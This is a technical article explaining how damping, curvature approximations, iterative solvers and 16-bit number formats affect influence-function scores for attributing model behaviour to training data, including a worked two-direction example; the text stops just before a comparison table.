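# Damping and Numerical Precision in Influence-Function Attribution

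## Influence functions, curvature and number formats

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behavior. The technique comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning. Researchers use it to trace a language model's answers back to documents in its training data, to find mislabeled examples and to pick data for fine-tuning. The calculation combines two gradients with the inverse of a very large matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Small errors in that matrix can become large errors in its inverse, so practitioners first add a constant called damping. Damping changes the influence scores, and so does computing or storing gradients in 16 bits per number instead of 32, which many people do to save space.

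### From removal to a formula

The direct way to test whether a particular training document led to a model's surprising answer is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the document, training again, and seeing how the answer changes. Doing this for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Influence functions use derivatives to estimate the change without retraining.

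In this section, θ denotes the model's parameters and ℓ_i(θ) denotes the loss on training example i. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all n examples. The gradient ∇ℓ_i is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which example i's loss changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes curvature. If the parameters move by a small step Δ, the average gradient changes by about HΔ.

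Now give example i a little extra weight ε in the training loss. At the old optimum the average gradient was zero, and the extra weight adds ε∇ℓ_i to it. The parameters have to move until the total is zero again, so HΔ + ε∇ℓ_i = 0, and therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ_i. Removing the example amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ_i. To turn this into an effect on some output f, multiply by the query gradient ∇f, the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. Leaving out the constant 1/n gives the influence score:

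**I(i) = ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i**

If f is the loss on a test example, a positive score means that removing the training example would raise that loss, so the training example was helping. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of giving the example more weight. Scores from two papers can therefore have opposite signs but describe the same effect.

The inverse is easier to understand one direction at a time. H is symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular, and the curvature along eigenvector j is the eigenvalue σ_j. If q_j and t_j are the components of the query gradient and the training gradient along that direction, the score is the sum over j of q_j t_j / σ_j. When σ_j is small, the loss on the rest of the training data rises slowly as the model moves along direction j, so one example can move the model a long way. Koh and Liang showed that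 H⁻¹ matters using a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the same label as the test image was scored as helpful, although many were harmful.

Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network. With p parameters, H has p² entries, about 6 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. The score only requires an inverse-Hessian-vector product, H⁻¹v, for a given vector v. Implementations usually solve for H⁻¹∇f once per query, then take its dot product with each training gradient. Iterative solvers can compute H⁻¹∇f without storing H, because multiplying H by a vector takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient. Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients and LiSSA, a stochastic method that takes less compute and builds up the answer from small samples of the training data. LiSSA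 still often takes thousands of steps to give accurate results.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that every eigenvalue of H there is positive. Logistic regression with a little weight regularization meets these conditions. Koh and Liang's predictions for such a model on ten-class digit recognition closely matched the results of retraining.

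*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with H in neural networks. First, a network with more parameters than the data can pin down has many equally good solutions. Moving between them leaves the loss unchanged, so some eigenvalues of H are zero and H has no inverse. Second, people usually stop training before the network converges, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, H can have negative eigenvalues, and dividing by a negative σ_j reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

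Koh and Liang's remedy was to add a constant λ to the curvature. They tried it on a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With λ = 0.01, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images. This is encouraging, but the case was easy because the network had only 2,616 parameters and the actual changes were measured by training for 30,000 more steps from the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch.

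Juhan Bae and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), asked what the damped formula computes in a modern network. They split its error against real retraining into five parts and found that three, all stemming from the two problems above, dominated. They then defined a different problem whose solution the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. This problem starts from the trained weights, converged or not, and adds the chosen example's loss with a small coefficient. It penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training data and changes in the weights themselves. The second penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance the weights move, so the damping constant λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The problem has a well-defined local solution for any λ above zero.

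This fix changes what the score estimates. A score can be a good estimate of that local response but a poor estimate of what retraining without the example would do. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this. They test their scores against the local response and leave aside how well it captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about.

### Replacing the Hessian

The formula for the local response uses the **Gauss-Newton matrix** G instead of H. G is the average over training examples of JᵀH_ŷJ, where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and H_ŷ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. It treats the network as linear around its current weights and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss function. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as the cross-entropy used for language models, H_ŷ has no negative eigenvalues.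 G then has none either, since for any direction v, vᵀGv is an average of nonnegative terms (Jv)ᵀH_ŷ(Jv). However, zero eigenvalues are common in overparameterized networks, and a matrix that has them cannot be inverted. Recent work such as *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore uses G + λI, where I is the identity matrix.

The **Fisher matrix** is built from gradients of the log-probability of labels sampled from the model's own predictions on training inputs. Each gradient is multiplied by its own transpose, and the products are averaged over many draws. For networks with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss, the result equals G, so G can be estimated using only first derivatives. The empirical Fisher uses the actual training labels instead of sampled ones. Grosse and colleagues warn that it has less favorable properties, but *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang,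 Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to analyze damping. A value of λ that suits one paper's curvature matrix therefore need not suit another's.

Either matrix is as big as the Hessian. **K-FAC** (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) approximates it with much smaller matrices by making two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, it treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients arriving at the layer's outputs. Each block then becomes a Kronecker product A ⊗ S, where A holds the second moments of the activations and S holds those of the output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S have about 17 million each. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need to be inverted.

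**EK-FAC**, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces its eigenvalues. It projects sampled gradients onto each eigenvector and uses the mean square of the projections as the new σ_j. This requires storing one number per weight, which is feasible. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the multilayer-perceptron layers. In their tests it was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. However, the eigenvectors still depend on K-FAC's independence assumptions, and EK-FAC ignores correlations between these directions.

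EK-FAC also makes damping simple to state. Adding λI to the matrix leaves the eigenvectors alone and adds λ to each eigenvalue, so the score becomes

**I(i) = Σ_j q_j t_j / (σ_j + λ)**

With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a flat direction with σ_j = 10⁻⁶ falls from a million to about 100, while the multiplier for a direction with σ_j = 1 barely changes. Because the change is uneven across directions, damping can reorder examples as well as shrink their scores.

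### Testing scores against retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test of an influence score. An experimenter removes one example, retrains the model and records the change in the output, then repeats this for many examples and correlates the changes with the scores. The test is weak in large networks because removing one example out of millions usually has a tiny effect, which the randomness of training can easily hide.

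The linear datamodeling score (LDS) gets a stronger signal by removing many examples at once. The evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For a given query, the prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' influence scores, with the sign set to match the output being measured. LDS is the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs. Since Spearman correlation uses only ranks, multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves LDS unchanged. Because LDS tests sums over large groups, a good value is only indirect evidence that the top 20 examples for a query are the right ones.

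Both tests take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues say they usually require hundreds or even thousands of retrained models, though their own study of small networks used 50 for each experiment. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, used 100 for GPT-2, each trained on half the data, and avoided the retraining by reusing published results from others. The same retrained models can be used to compare any number of damping values, so they need to be trained only once for each model and dataset, but even that takes too much compute for a model with billions of parameters.

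At that size, Heo and colleagues instead measure how closely a method's ranking matches the one from uncompressed EK-FAC. They checked this measure on GPT-2, where they could also compute LDS. Across 28 configurations, agreement on the top 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with LDS, and agreement over the whole ranking had a correlation of 0.84. These results are decent support for using the measure to compare compression methods, but it can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself, including those from a bad choice of damping.

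### Gradient stores and number formats

A training gradient does not depend on the query, so anyone who plans to run many queries on one model can compute the gradients once and save them to disk as a gradient store, instead of repeating the passes over the training data. These stores can be very large. Heo and colleagues note that one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, so a million examples would fill 16 petabytes. For the OLMo 2 family of open models, they report 2.1 GB per example at 1 billion parameters and 62.4 GB at 32 billion, excluding the embeddings and the output layer. Most stores therefore hold a compressed version with far fewer coordinates. Using fewer bits per coordinate also saves space, and it speeds up the arithmetic. *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) lists peak rates on Nvidia's H100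 chip that are twice as high for 16-bit formats as for TF32.

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a significand that holds its digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give finer steps. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error from rounding an in-range number to the format, and it equals 2⁻ᵖ for p significand bits. The table counts the significand's leading 1, which the formats don't store; some papers count only the stored bits and give one fewer. The limits for fp32 and fp16 follow *Half precision wave simulation* (2023), and those for bf16 follow Nicholas Higham's *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018).

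| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Largest value | Smallest normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bf16 | 8 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ |

TF32 is a 19-bit Nvidia format for fast matrix multiplication. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) notes that the chip keeps TF32 values in 32-bit registers, so the format saves no memory over fp32. The choice for storage is between the two 16-bit formats, which fail in different ways.

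The danger with fp16 is its narrow range. Below its smallest normal value, fp16 uses "subnormal" numbers, which lose precision as they shrink, down to a minimum of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Gradient entries are often this small. For example, a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 8 billion parameters has entries of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the normal limit. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard workaround, loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant to move the gradients up into fp16's range. Underflow can also damage the curvature matrix. Carson warns that it can make a matrix lose its positive definiteness, the property that damping is meant to secure.

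bf16 has the same number of exponent bits as fp32, so range is not a concern, but it is less precise. The next number after 1 is 1.0078, so 1.003 rounds to 1. Training can still work well with bf16. Kalamkar and colleagues trained image, speech and translation models with emulated bf16 and matched fp32 results without changing any settings. But they added up products in fp32 and kept an fp32 copy of the weights for the updates, so their result is for mixed precision. Training can also correct errors over many thousands of steps, whereas an influence score depends on one query gradient and one training gradient, including the rounding errors in each.

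## How damping changes influence scores

Damping enters the score only through the denominators of the sum Σ_j q_j t_j / (σ_j + λ). The product q_j t_j measures how strongly the query gradient and the training gradient agree along direction j, and 1/(σ_j + λ) is the weight on that agreement. The weight is close to its undamped value, 1/σ_j, when σ_j is well above λ, and close to 1/λ when σ_j is well below λ, however flat the direction is. If no eigenvalue is negative, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

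### Damping as a filter

The weight can also be written as (1/σ_j) × σ_j/(σ_j + λ), where the second factor is the share of the undamped weight that remains after damping. This share is 99% when σ_j = 100λ, 50% when σ_j = λ, and 1% when σ_j = λ/100, so it falls gradually as directions get flatter. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022), which deals with nested optimization problems that need the same inverse, describes damping as diminishing the low-curvature directions so that the high-curvature ones count most.

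The damped score suppresses flat directions compared with the undamped score, but suppresses sharp directions compared with the plain inner product of the two gradients. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) uses the second comparison. It multiplies the damped inverse by λ, which changes no ranking, and gets weights of λ/(σ_j + λ). These are near 0 for sharp directions and near 1 for flat ones, so the paper describes the damped inverse as removing the sharpest directions from a gradient and keeping the flat ones.

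Klochkov and Liu suspect that in a language model the sharp directions carry sentence structure and common keywords, while the flat ones carry specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and measured how similar the gradients were in OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Unrelated sentences generally had more similar gradients under the plain inner product than under the damped inverse with λ = 5, so paraphrases stood out better with the inverse. This fits their hypothesis, but they tested only 20 sentences at one value of λ and didn't examine what the individual directions represent.

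### Very small and very large damping

As λ shrinks toward zero, the flat directions take over, until even a trace of agreement there can outweigh everything else.

Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero are harmless with the empirical Fisher matrix, even though their weight is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The matrix's eigenvalue along direction j is the average of t_j² over the training examples, so if the eigenvalue is zero, every t_j is zero too. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) uses this property to show that the part of the query gradient in those directions has no effect on the exact score. A small but nonzero eigenvalue gives a much weaker guarantee. With a million training examples and σ_j = 10⁻⁶, a single example could still have t_j = 1 if t_j were zero for all the others.

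At the other extreme, when λ is far above every eigenvalue, all the weights are close to 1/λ. The scores shrink toward zero, but their order becomes that of the plain inner product Σ_j q_j t_j, so the curvature matrix no longer affects the ranking. People sometimes use this inner product as a separate attribution method, called "Hessian-free".

How large λ has to be depends on the model. Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue at about 780 for OPT, 1,600 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and 5,600 for Mistral 7B. The mean eigenvalue for OPT was only about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A λ of 1 would therefore be far above nearly all of OPT's eigenvalues but far below the largest. Most directions would have nearly the same weight as in the plain inner product, but those with the largest eigenvalues would have their weight cut by a factor of several hundred. Most practical choices of λ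 probably fall in the wide range between the two limits.

### A worked example

Take a model with only two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001. The query gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and training example B has gradient (0.2, 0.1). A agrees with the query only in the sharp direction. B has a much shorter gradient, and its plain inner product with the query is 0.21, against 1 for A. The damped scores are

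**A: 1/(1 + λ)**

**B: 0.2/(1 + λ) + 0.01/(0.001 + λ)**

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.20 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Without damping, B's score is ten times A's, and almost all of it comes from an agreement of 0.01 multiplied by 1,000. At λ = 0.05, which is about a tenth of the mean eigenvalue and so close to a common default, B loses 96% of its score and A loses 5%. The order flips where the two scores are equal, at 0.8/(1 + λ) = 0.01/(0.001 + λ), which gives λ = 0.0092/0.79, or about 0.012.

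The flip happens because A and B split their scores differently between sharp and flat directions. If every example had the same split, changing λ would rescale all the scores together and leave the ranking unchanged. With k directions, the difference between two examples' scores is a polynomial in λ of degree at most k − 1 divided by a positive number, so the examples can swap places up to k − 1 times, or once if there are two directions. With three or more directions, two examples can therefore have the same order at two values of λ but the opposite order in between.

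If the loss were exactly this quadratic bowl and training had reached the bottom, the undamped scores would be correct and damping would introduce error. But the undamped score for B is very sensitive to the small eigenvalue. If the true value were 0.002 instead of 0.001, B's score would drop from 10.2 to 5.2, while at λ = 0.05 the same mistake changes it by less than 0.004. The undamped score also assumes that the loss stays quadratic over the long distance the model would have to move along the flat direction. Damping makes scores less sensitive to errors in the curvature, but they are no longer exact under ideal conditions. This example doesn't show how much damping is best for a given network, but it makes one result from Wang, Deng and colleagues unsurprising: in one setting, agreement with retraining tripled when they raised λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻².

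### Counting the directions that survive

The last column of the table is the **effective dimension**, the sum of the surviving shares:

**d(λ) = Σ_j σ_j / (σ_j + λ)**

A direction with σ_j far above λ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one far below adds nearly 0. At λ = 0, the sum equals the rank of the curvature matrix, which is 2 in the example. At λ = 0.001, the flat direction contributes 0.5. At λ = 0.05, the sharp direction contributes 0.952 and the flat one 0.020, for a total of 0.97.

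Listing all the eigenvalues of a large model is infeasible, but their sum gives an upper bound on the effective dimension d(λ). Each term of d(λ) is at most σ_j/λ, so d(λ) is at most the sum of the eigenvalues divided by λ. Based on Klochkov and Liu's estimates, that sum is about 12,000 for OPT. With their λ of 5, the effective dimension of this 1.3-billion-parameter model is at most about 2,400.

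The effective dimension matters when gradients are compressed. Hu and colleagues study random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to m coordinates. They prove that without damping, projection preserves the scores only if m is at least the rank of the curvature matrix. In large networks, that rank is typically about the number of training examples. With damping, m only has to grow in proportion to the effective dimension. Wang, Deng and colleagues observe that scores become more sensitive to λ as the projection dimension increases, which fits this result. Their intuition is that more coordinates bring the projected matrix closer to being singular (having no inverse).

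However, the guarantee can allow an error larger than the score itself. It limits the error to a fraction ε of √(I₀(q,q) · I₀(t,t)), where I₀(q,q) is the undamped score of the query gradient with itself and I₀(t,t) is that of the training gradient with itself. For the query and B in the example, the square root is about 10.5, so even ε = 0.05 allows an error of 0.53 in B's score, which is only 0.39 at λ = 0.05. This is a worst-case bound, and real errors may be much smaller.

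Effective dimension also does not account for the gradients. It counts the directions that damping leaves mostly unchanged, but a direction that damping suppresses may have held most of the agreement between the gradients of a particular query and training example.

### Negative eigenvalues

All of this assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, which is true of the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices. The true Hessian of a neural network can have negative eigenvalues, and adding damping can then make a score worse. An eigenvalue of −0.01 has an undamped weight of −100. With λ = 0.0099, the denominator is −0.0001 and the weight is −10,000. At λ = 0.01 the inverse doesn't exist, and at λ = 0.0101 the weight is +10,000. At λ = 0.02 the weight is +100, the same size as without damping but with the opposite sign.

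If the eigenvalue 0.001 in the worked example were −0.01 instead, B would score −99.8 at λ = 0.0099 and +100.2 at λ = 0.0101. If the query is a test loss, that small change in λ switches B's rating from very harmful to very helpful. A real network has many negative eigenvalues σ_j, and each causes a similar blow-up at λ = −σ_j.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) reports that the most negative eigenvalue in a ResNet image classifier was about −5, while the regularization was around 10⁻⁴. Damping with that λ leaves the weight of the σ_j = −5 direction at almost exactly −0.2, which is small but still has the reversed sign. The larger problem is the many eigenvalues clustered near zero, because some of them may fall close to −λ. Raising λ above 5 would fix both problems, but it would put λ far above most of the positive eigenvalues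 and push the ranking toward the plain inner product.

The undamped formula still has a meaning when some eigenvalues are negative, as long as none is zero. Schioppa and colleagues prove that a slight change to the training loss moves a stationary point slightly, and that the formula gives the direction and speed of this movement. A stationary point is anywhere the gradient is zero, so it may be a saddle, and retraining is not guaranteed to end up there. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that it would. Along a direction of negative curvature, a quadratic model of the loss slopes downward forever, and the measured curvature poorly predicts the loss more than a short step away. If λ is close to the size of a negative eigenvalue, the score loses even the stationary-point interpretation, because its size then depends mostly on how nearly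 the two numbers cancel.

Schioppa and colleagues instead recommend keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, which they find with Arnoldi iteration. Dropping the other directions avoids dividing by numbers near zero, but the direction with σ_j = −5 would remain, with its sign reversed. Switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix avoids both problems.

### How the solvers fail

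The calculations so far use an exact inverse. In practice, people often approximate H⁻¹∇f with conjugate gradient or LiSSA, which fail in different ways.

Conjugate gradient computes (H + λI)⁻¹v by finding the vector x that minimizes ½xᵀ(H + λI)x − xᵀv, which works provided that H + λI is positive definite. The method picks a search direction, moves to the lowest point along it, picks another direction that won't undo the progress so far, and repeats. If H + λI has a negative eigenvalue, the method can reach a search direction p with pᵀ(H + λI)p below zero. The function has no lowest point along p, and the usual step-length formula leads to a maximum. Optimization codes often stop there and use the direction they have found, as *Algorithms for solving optimization problems arising from deep neural net models* (2018) describes. An influence-score calculation that stops there has not finished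 solving for x.

This can easily look like a failure of influence functions themselves. When Schioppa and colleagues used conjugate gradient, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was around zero. They switched to the conjugate residual method, which doesn't require a positive definite matrix, and they recommend it so that nobody blames influence functions for a solver's error. But the conjugate residual method solves the equation as given, so the reversed signs and near-cancellations from the true Hessian remain in the answer. Conjugate gradient also takes a lot of compute on large datasets, since each step uses every training example, and it works poorly with the noise from using small batches instead.

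LiSSA works with small batches. It builds on the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which is valid when |1 − a| is below 1. Starting from x = 0, each step replaces x with x + α(v − (H + λI)x), where α is a step size. Along direction j, write s = σ_j + λ. After J steps, the weight on that direction is

**w_J = [1 − (1 − αs)^J] / s**

This approaches the correct value, 1/s, only if |1 − αs| is below 1, so s must lie between 0 and 2/α. If the step size is too large for the sharpest direction, (1 − αs)^J flips sign at every step and grows. Klochkov and Liu recommend an α of about 0.0002 for Mistral 7B. Koh and Liang in effect used α = 1, which works if no example's Hessian has an eigenvalue above 1. They suggested scaling the loss down if one does.

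If s is negative, the iteration diverges whatever the step size. With s = −5 and α = 0.01, the divergence is easy to notice because the power grows by 5% at every step and passes 10²¹ within 1,000 steps. It is harder to notice when s is only slightly negative. With s = −0.0001 and the same α, the weight after 5,000 steps is about +50 and rising slowly, while the exact inverse is −10,000. Stopping there gives a weight that looks plausible but has the wrong sign and is far too small in magnitude.

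*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) adds λ = 0.01 to prevent this kind of divergence, but it computes influence only for the last layer. If that layer is linear and the loss is cross-entropy, as in most classifiers, its part of the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues even before damping. The study's success with 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that 0.01 would be enough for a whole network.

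LiSSA can also diverge when s and α are both suitable for the average matrix. A single batch may have much higher curvature in some direction than the full dataset does, so a step that is safe for the average matrix overshoots. Klochkov and Liu show that the batch size should be at least a small multiple of the ratio of the sum of the eigenvalues to the largest eigenvalue. They recommend at least 100 images per batch for ResNet-18, and 30 to 200 tokens for the three language models they measured, which is easily met by a single training sequence. In a test on ResNet-18, LiSSA took longer to converge with batches of 10 than with batches of 100 or 200, even after ten runs were averaged. These figures are for the Gauss-Newton matrix with λ = 5.

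### Stopping early adds hidden damping

LiSSA can be stable and still give the scores for a different λ from the one the user chose. The formula for w_J shows why. In a sharp direction, where αJs is much larger than 1, (1 − αs)^J is close to 0 and the weight is approximately 1/s, the correct value. In a flat direction, where αJs is much smaller than 1, (1 − αs)^J is approximately 1 − αJs, so the weight is approximately αJ, however small s is.

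So stopping after J steps caps every weight at αJ, just as damping of 1/(αJ) would. The two limits match those of a single formula:

**w_J ≈ 1 / (σ_j + λ + 1/(αJ))**

The approximation is less accurate between the limits, but for small steps the true weight exceeds it by at most about 30%. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula in this form. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* gives the version without λ and credits it to earlier work on spectral regularization.

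In the worked example with λ = 0 and α = 0.5, the hidden damping after 40 steps is 1/(0.5 × 40) = 0.05. A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.40, nearly the same as with an explicit λ of 0.05, and A ranks first. B overtakes A at step 167. A's score is within 1% of its final value after 7 steps, while B's takes about 9,200. Anyone who judged convergence by A's score alone would stop too soon and report the wrong order for the undamped formula. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that scores agree less well with retraining when the flat directions, which converge last, are left out.

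Explicit damping reduces the number of steps LiSSA needs to a few times 1/(αλ), because s can never be smaller than λ. Klochkov and Liu use 2/(αλ) steps for their recommended settings, which leaves the weight in the flattest directions about 14% short of 1/λ. Their large damping, λ = 5, makes the method practical by keeping this to between 150 and 2,000 steps, depending on the model.

Running enough steps for a small λ to take effect may be impractical. Suppose someone sets λ = 0.01 for Llama 1 with α = 0.0005, the step size that Klochkov and Liu recommend for it, and runs the 5,000 steps that Koh and Liang used for logistic regression. Then αJ is 2.5 and the hidden damping is 0.4, forty times the chosen λ. Lowering λ to 0.001 would change the scores very little, and someone could wrongly conclude that they aren't sensitive to damping. Reducing the hidden damping to 0.01 would take 200,000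 steps for every query.

Hidden damping isn't always a mistake. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* points out that, for a quadratic loss, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as penalizing movement away from the starting weights. A damped score can therefore represent how the model would respond to a limited amount of further training, which may be a reasonable thing to measure. But the amount of damping then depends on the step size α and the number of steps J as well as λ. Two papers that both use λ = 0.01 may report quite different scores, and readers can't tell whether the scores are comparable unless both papers also give α and J.

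## The case for a fixed damping rule

A standard value of λ would be useful if step sizes and stopping times can change the damping without anyone noticing. Some researchers think that λ describes how far, or for how long, a model responds to a change in its training data, and that this meaning can determine its value. A rule would also avoid the need to choose λ by experiment, which requires retraining that is infeasible for large language models.

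### Damping as a penalty on movement

The derivation of the influence score gave example i a small extra weight ε and asked where the optimum moves. Now suppose that retraining also carries a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the current parameters. For a small step Δ, the penalty adds λΔ to the gradient, so the condition for the new optimum becomes

**HΔ + λΔ + ε∇ℓ_i = 0, and therefore Δ = −ε(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ_i**

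This is the damped formula, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* points out that it gives a first-order approximation to the result of penalized retraining. In the worked example with two directions, training example B had a gradient component of 0.1 along the flat direction, where the curvature was 0.001. The optimum moves 100ε along that direction without the penalty, but only about 2ε with λ = 0.05.

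This version still assumes that training reached an optimum. If training stopped early, the average training gradient g is not zero, and the condition becomes g + (H + λI)Δ + ε∇ℓ_i = 0. The parameters then move by −(H + λI)⁻¹g even when ε is zero, which reflects what further training on all the documents would do. Someone asking about one document doesn't want that movement to dominate the answer.

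### The proximal Bregman response function

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) removes this effect by replacing the training loss with an objective that the trained parameters already minimize. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, u_k the network's outputs on training example k, and û_k those outputs at θ̂. Let L_k be the loss on example k as a function of the outputs. The Bregman divergence is the gap between this loss and its tangent at the old outputs:

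**D_k(θ) = L_k(u_k) − L_k(û_k) − ∇L_k(û_k)ᵀ(u_k − û_k)**

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so D_k is never negative, and it is zero at θ̂. For softmax outputs with cross-entropy loss, D_k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old predicted probabilities to the new ones. The correct label cancels out, so the divergence penalizes any change in the model's predictions, whether or not the old predictions were right.

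The PBRF is the θ that minimizes the following objective, as a function of ε:

**(1/n) Σ_k D_k(θ) + εℓ_i(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²**

The gradient of D_k is J_kᵀ[∇L_k(u_k) − ∇L_k(û_k)], where J_k holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. At θ̂ the bracket is zero. Differentiating again gives J_kᵀH_ŷJ_k plus a term in which the network's own second derivatives multiply the same bracket, so that term vanishes too. Averaged over the training data, what remains is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the response to a small ε is

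**Δ = −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ_i**

*Steering by Influence* describes the damped formula as the exact influence for a different object, so G is not a substitute for the Hessian here. The derivation uses the implicit function theorem, which requires the matrix of second derivatives at θ̂ to be invertible, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains. Any λ above zero guarantees invertibility.

To test the idea, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* compared influence scores with several kinds of retraining. The experiments deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. For a multilayer perceptron, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with ordinary retraining from the trained weights, and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. Across five architectures, the correlation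 with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

Rankings agreed less well. The rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.99 for two networks but 0.77, 0.76 and 0.52 for the others. These figures are noisy because each network had only 20 deletions, but they matter more than the higher correlations to someone who wants the top documents for a query.

The PBRF gives every positive λ a meaning but provides no basis for choosing among them. The experiments used a hand-picked λ, usually 0.001. Choosing the λ whose scores best match the PBRF would not work, because the PBRF changes with λ. Scores differ from the PBRF only because of linearization error and solver error, and the same study found that more damping reduces both. Tuning for agreement would therefore tend to select the largest λ available, which would widen the gap to unpenalized retraining.

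### A value from the length of training

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derived a specific damping value by following an example's effect through the training run. Their method, SOURCE, starts from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters against the gradient of a random batch at each step. Giving an example extra weight ε adds a push whenever the example appears in a batch. Averaged over random batches, the push along direction j is −ηεt_j/n per step, where η is the learning rate and t_j is the component of the example's gradient along j.

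Later steps partly undo each push. If the curvature along direction j is σ, one step of gradient descent multiplies any displacement in that direction by 1 − ησ. A push made i steps before the end has therefore shrunk by a factor of (1 − ησ)ⁱ. Adding up the pushes from K steps, and leaving out −εt_j/n, gives

**η Σ_{i=0}^{K−1} (1 − ησ)ⁱ = [1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ]/σ ≈ (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ**

This is the same geometric series that gave early-stopped LiSSA its hidden damping, but the steps are now those of training itself, so ηK takes the place of αJ. As σ approaches zero, the expression approaches ηK and the damped weight 1/(σ + λ) approaches 1/λ. Setting the two equal there gives

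**λ = 1/(ηK)**

Bae and colleagues give the same formula, with η as the average learning rate. For ηK = 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, the weights compare as follows:

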